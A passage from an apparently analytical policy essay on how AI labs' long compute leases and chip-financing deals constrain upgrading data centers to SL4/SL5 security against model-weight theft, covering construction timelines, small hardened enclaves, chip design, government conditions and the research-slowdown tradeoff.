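A lease commits a lab to a building, and often to its power supply, for longer than the other contracts do. Anthropic's 20-year lease with TeraWulf in Kentucky is worth $19 billion, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026), or about $950 million a year. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one colocation company's power contract, Global Data Center Hub reports, so a lab that leaves a building can owe more than the rent.

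A lab that leases a building may still control what goes inside it. Because Anthropic commits to buildings early and chooses the chips later, it can still order better-protected chips and shielded racks for a hall it has already leased. It has less freedom once the chips are installed, since other companies may own them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A lab that wanted to modify leased chips or replace them early would probably need the owner's consent, and perhaps the lenders' too.

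### An illustration: the lab finds out in June 2028

Suppose a lab has promised Amazon $110 billion over the 120 months from May 2026, in equal monthly payments of about $917 million. The $110 billion minimum and the term are Anthropic's actual ones, but the rest of the example is invented. At the end of June 2028, the lab discovers that its next model needs SL4 or SL5. It has paid about $24 billion over 26 months and still owes about $86 billion over the remaining 94. The lab cannot cancel because Amazon has not breached the contract.

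The $86 billion is a heavy obligation, but how much of it the lab would waste depends on what it does next:

- **Amazon builds a hardened site.** The lab spends the same money there. If hardened machines cost 20 percent more, the $86 billion buys what about $72 billion would have bought at the ordinary price. The lab pays for security with less computing and needs no extra cash.
- **The lab moves its sensitive work elsewhere and fills the gap.** It runs released models on the Amazon machines and pays another company for the hardened site. It wastes nothing at Amazon, but its total bill rises.
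- **The lab moves its sensitive work and leaves a gap.** If a tenth of the Amazon capacity stays idle for the rest of the term, the lab wastes about $8.6 billion.

Anthropic has long had more demand than it could serve, so it could probably fill the gap. A lab that had stopped growing would be in a worse position.

The actual payments are unlikely to be equal. If they started low and rose as Amazon delivered more capacity, the lab would owe more than $86 billion in June 2028. Amazon is also a lender. Mint's *Explained* reports that it will finance Anthropic with up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches agreed capacity milestones. A lab that postponed new capacity while builders hardened a site might have to wait longer for such loans.

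### How long a new site takes

The lab in the illustration could probably cover the cost, but it would also have to wait for construction. Published schedules for ordinary AI data centers give a rough lower limit on how long that would take.

| Site | Starting point | Expected opening | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and Fluidstack, Texas and New York | Announced November 2025 | In stages through 2026 | About a year |
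| TeraWulf's campus for Anthropic, Kentucky | Lease reported July 2026 | First phase in the second half of 2027, the rest by 2028 | 12 to 18 months for the first phase |
| Nscale's Monarch campus, West Virginia | Plans unveiled January 2026 | First phase at the end of 2027 | About two years |
| OpenAI's PORTS-Pike campus, Ohio | Six-year construction program | 2032 | Six years for the whole site |

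The short times are somewhat misleading because developers often secure land and power before announcing a project. Chips add little delay if the lab orders them during construction, since Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

None of these schedules includes the continuous barrier, radio shielding and separate power equipment of an SL5 site. Thiergart and colleagues want designers to build in the shielding from the start wherever feasible, and to consider fences and controlled areas when choosing the site and laying out the buildings. Nevo gives no construction schedule for the full-scale SL5 sites he proposes.

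If the lab began in July 2028 with land and power already available, the site could, optimistically, open two years later, in mid-2030. By then the lab would have paid Amazon another $22 billion and would still owe $64 billion. If it needed six years, the site would open in mid-2034, with less than two years left on the Amazon contract. Either way, the lab would have to keep its dangerous model in weaker facilities for years or stop developing it.

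New sites can also be late. In September 2026 Oracle invoked force majeure over a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. A force majeure clause excuses a company when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, attributes the trouble to opposition from environmental groups and regulatory setbacks over power.

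Local resistance to data centers is growing. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after campaigning for curbs on data-center construction, and that voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure. A lab that starts looking for a site in 2028 may find fewer communities willing to accept a data center.

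### New terms with the same provider

The fastest way to raise security after signing is to change how the provider runs a site the lab already uses. The provider could reserve a separate room, add guards and device sweeps, vet its technicians, send them in pairs, and admit the lab's inspectors. On a lenient reading of RAND's rules about third parties, these changes could take a dedicated cluster from SL3 most of the way to SL4. The cluster could not reach SL5 this way, because the changes would not add tamper protection to the chips or turn a crowded hall into a sealed enclosure.

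The lab and the provider could agree on new terms within weeks or months, but carrying them out would take longer. If the provider had 200 technicians to screen and could finish five a week, screening alone would take 40 weeks. The lab could use the hall in the meantime with a small group of approved technicians, but repairs would be slower.

The published contract between OpenAI and CoreWeave suggests that the lab would pay the provider's cost plus a margin for added security. Guards and vetting are cheap compared with AI chips. The larger cost may be unused capacity, for example if a limit on outgoing data prevents the lab from using a data hall to serve customers.

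Whether the provider agrees depends on what the lab can offer. Anthropic amended its contracts with Google and SpaceXAI several times in 2026 while it was buying more from both, so these contracts can change when both sides want something. Anthropic's best opportunity to raise its security level is probably the negotiation over future TPU capacity, which was still under way in October.

A lab could also negotiate the upgrade in advance. The provider would design one hall with enough space and floor strength for shielding, and promise to convert it for a fixed price within a set time of the lab's request. The lab would pay a fee for this option. Under CoreWeave's published terms, by contrast, OpenAI would have to settle feasibility and price when it made the request, at a time when it would be in a hurry.

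### A small enclave for the most dangerous models

A lab does not have to harden everything it rents. The SL5 draft allows a hardened area and an ordinary one in the same facility if no network connects them. A provider could therefore build a hardened area in one part of a new campus, and the lab could keep only its most dangerous models there.

Such an enclave could be fairly small. If a copy of the model occupies 20 chips, as in the earlier example, an enclave with 10,000 chips could run 500 copies at once. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips, and ITPro reports that Anthropic's first SpaceX deal is for up to 300 megawatts. At the same power per chip, the enclave would need about 14 megawatts, or 3 percent of the power Anthropic has reserved at Monarch. At the price in SpaceX's June prospectus, about $3,800 per chip per month, the chips would rent for roughly $460 million a year, not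 counting security spending. The lab in the illustration pays Amazon $11 billion a year, so it could afford this.

The main weakness is that a thief could copy the weights before they reached the enclave. Training a frontier model from scratch takes far more than 10,000 chips, so the lab would do it in an ordinary cluster. The lab could reduce this risk by moving the model early and doing the last stages of training inside the enclave. Anyone who had stolen the weights from the ordinary cluster would then have a less capable version, but this helps only if the late stages add much of what makes the model dangerous.

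The lab could not sell access from the protected network, so the model would also have to justify its cost through research inside the company. Most of Anthropic's computing already goes to such work. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, while serving customers took at most 27 percent. An enclave of 10,000 chips could hold only a small part of that work, and the lab would have to decide which researchers and projects had access to its best model.

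Nobody has published a construction time for such an enclave. The lab could order the chips 12 to 18 months ahead and have its technicians vetted while it waits, so adding a small room to a building still under construction might take about as long as getting the chips. Adding the room to a finished building would be harder. Anthropic's restricted clusters for its most sensitive models show that a lab can separate these models quickly, though Anthropic has not claimed that the clusters meet SL5.

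Nevo's proposed government pilot sites, which could house such a model in an emergency, do not exist yet either. A lab that wants a secure site for emergencies in 2028 has to start building one, or pay for a place in one, well before then.

### Buildings made for one lab

Anthropic and OpenAI are putting more of their work in sites that developers build for them. Anthropic told investors that it was shifting from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and chips it leases directly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A lab that is a site's only tenant can influence the design and doesn't share the site with the provider's other customers. How much control it gains over the people who work there depends on who runs the building.

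Anthropic's partners do most of the work of running the data centers under Anthropic Direct, despite the name. They obtain the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

A lab may not own the data centers it uses. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that Anthropic will rent a set of new data centers in the United States, which the Australian financial group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC will own and pay for. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but at the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

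An investor that owns a building normally has no reason to send people into the data hall, so the operator matters more for security. Fluidstack is the developer of Anthropic's sites in Texas and New York. Anthropic (2025) described the sites as "custom built for Anthropic with a focus on maximizing efficiency for our workloads," praised Fluidstack for its speed, and expected about 800 permanent jobs. Screening 800 people to the SL5 draft's top level would be a large but realistic task for a company with Anthropic's resources. The operator could also keep most of them outside the hardened area.

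Such a site could in principle reach SL4 if Anthropic negotiated control over who opens the servers. SL5 would require a sealed enclosure, but the first sites were designed and built quickly for efficiency. Later sites offer a better chance because the leases that had not started by June begin between 2026 and 2028, and some of them probably cover buildings whose plans Anthropic can still influence.

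OpenAI's equivalent is Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs it expects to share with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati investment company MGX. OpenAI names Oracle and the developer Vantage Data Centers as its partners at the Stargate site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, and it is working with the developer SB Energy at the PORTS-Pike site in Ohio.

PORTS-Pike may be the best candidate for hardening, because OpenAI had not finalized the design when it described the project. The site is connected with a former uranium-enrichment plant, and the project is already working with the Energy Department on its water supply. OpenAI could set aside one building for sensitive models while the rest of the campus served customers. But construction lasts until 2032, so OpenAI would have to build it in an early phase for it to be useful by the end of the decade.

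OpenAI made public commitments about its data centers on November 5, 2026. By Deutscher's account, they cover electricity costs, grid strain, noise, jobs and openness toward local residents. Security comes up only in an exception to one promise. OpenAI says it won't use non-disclosure agreements with local officials, except for "narrow protections covering legitimate security information" and business secrets. None of the commitments concerns the theft of model weights.

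The exception could still matter for a hardened site. OpenAI also promises to publish construction plans before it starts building, and a detailed plan would show an attacker where the barriers, guard posts and power equipment were. OpenAI could withhold those parts, but residents who already distrust data centers might not easily accept a claim of secrecy.

### Better chips

Chips that isolated their own memory, encrypted the links between them and resisted tampering would help at any site, because a lab would have to trust its provider's administrators and technicians much less. They would not stop a lab employee from misusing legitimate access, and they would not by themselves protect research methods that people discuss in offices.

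Chips also take longer to change than contracts. In the illustration, a lab that ordered chips in July 2028 would receive them between mid-2029 and early 2030, but engineers would have settled the chips' features well before the order. To have suitable chips in time, the lab would have to press for them at least two years before it knew whether it needed them.

A lab's influence would vary by chip maker. Anthropic already runs Claude on Trainium and has committed to later generations, so Amazon has a strong reason to listen to it. Nvidia has many customers competing for limited supply and can more easily refuse one of them. The lab's largest cost might be replacing old chips before their five-year leases expire. The makers would spread their design costs over every chip they sell.

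A lab can do part of this work itself. Thiergart and colleagues note that a lab can merge a model's operations into larger, checked programs without the chip maker's help, though this may make the lab's own software more complicated. Merging operations does not protect against a technician who attacks the hardware directly.

### Conditions set by government

A government can impose conditions on a provider that a single lab could not obtain by bargaining. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025, directed the Defense and Energy Departments to offer federal sites to companies that would build frontier AI data centers, with the aim of having the centers in full operation by the end of 2027. Those companies would have had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and the order named model weights among the assets to protect.

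The order put security conditions in the lease for the land, before construction began. They would have bound the company that built and ran the site, which a lab's own safety policy cannot do. But they covered only sites leased under the program, so they would not have applied if a lab kept the same weights in an ordinary commercial data center. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 with one that focused on speeding up data center permits.

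Nevo argues that companies will not reach SL5 without outside pressure, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not. He proposes a two-to-three-year national effort, coordinated by the White House, so that either the government or the labs could raise security quickly if that became important.

Some of his proposals address gaps that a lab cannot fill by contract. The government would set up test laboratories where specialists try to break into AI hardware, and it would draw up lists of trusted suppliers. It might also stockpile critical components, as it does oil, so that a lab could equip a secure site quickly. Better staff screening may require changes to employment law, and he cites the rules on nuclear plants as a precedent.

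These measures would take years, and full-scale government sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Existing commercial contracts would also stay in force. If a new law required SL4 for certain models in 2028, a lab with $86 billion left to spend at Amazon would still need Amazon to upgrade its data halls, and the two companies would have to agree on who paid. But the law would strengthen the lab's bargaining position, because Amazon's other AI customers would need the same upgrades.

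Legislators are paying attention to data centers mainly for reasons other than security. In a policy paper released alongside its November commitments, OpenAI asked lawmakers to restrict non-disclosure agreements, make developers cover their electricity costs and reward data centers that cut their power use at peak times. A bill on these issues could also set security standards for the sites that hold the most capable models, but Deutscher reports no such proposal from OpenAI.

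### Does hardening slow research too much?

Security at this level imposes burdens beyond construction. Besides limiting how code runs in a weight enclave, the SL5 draft requires all outside data, including training data, to stay in an isolated area until it has been screened for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no method reliably detects such attacks by sophisticated adversaries. Strict screening could therefore delay useful data and still miss the most sophisticated attacks.

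The delay could matter commercially. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's S-1 that the company's core plan is to have AI speed up AI development, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. A lab that believes this will resist anything that slows its researchers, especially when it has the strongest model and the most to gain from another few months of progress.

Nevo replies that a lab or a government can prepare for SL5 without turning it on. Even if a lab did turn it on, the looser rules outside the enclaves would let much of the fast, untidy work of research continue.

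The reply is convincing about preparation, which costs money but hardly slows a lab down, and less convincing about what happens afterward. A lab would need SL5 most when its models could automate research, which is also when a slowdown would do it the most harm. A lab that had prepared everything could therefore keep postponing the final step to SL5.

A lab deciding whether to adopt SL5 must weigh the research time it would lose against the reduction in the chance of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is six months ahead of its closest rival and that full SL5 rules would slow its research by 10 percent, which would shorten its lead by 1.2 months over a year. If a rival stole the model, the lab would lose all six months. Judged by the lead alone, the rules would be worthwhile only if they lowered that year's chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. In the earlier example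 of six providers, the total chance of theft was only 11.4 percent, so this lab would decide against SL5 even if the rules eliminated the risk.

If the rules slowed research by only 3 percent, the lab would need a reduction of 6 points, and it might well accept the rules. The decision therefore depends mainly on the size of the slowdown, and no lab has published a measurement of it. A small pilot enclave would let a lab measure the slowdown, which is a good reason to build one early.

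The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the company. If a hostile state used the stolen model for cyberattacks, most of the damage would fall on others, and the lab would have no commercial reason to consider it. With a rule that applied to every American lab, the government would take that harm into account without putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others. The rule would not slow labs in other countries, so the government would have to decide how much of the American lead over them to risk.
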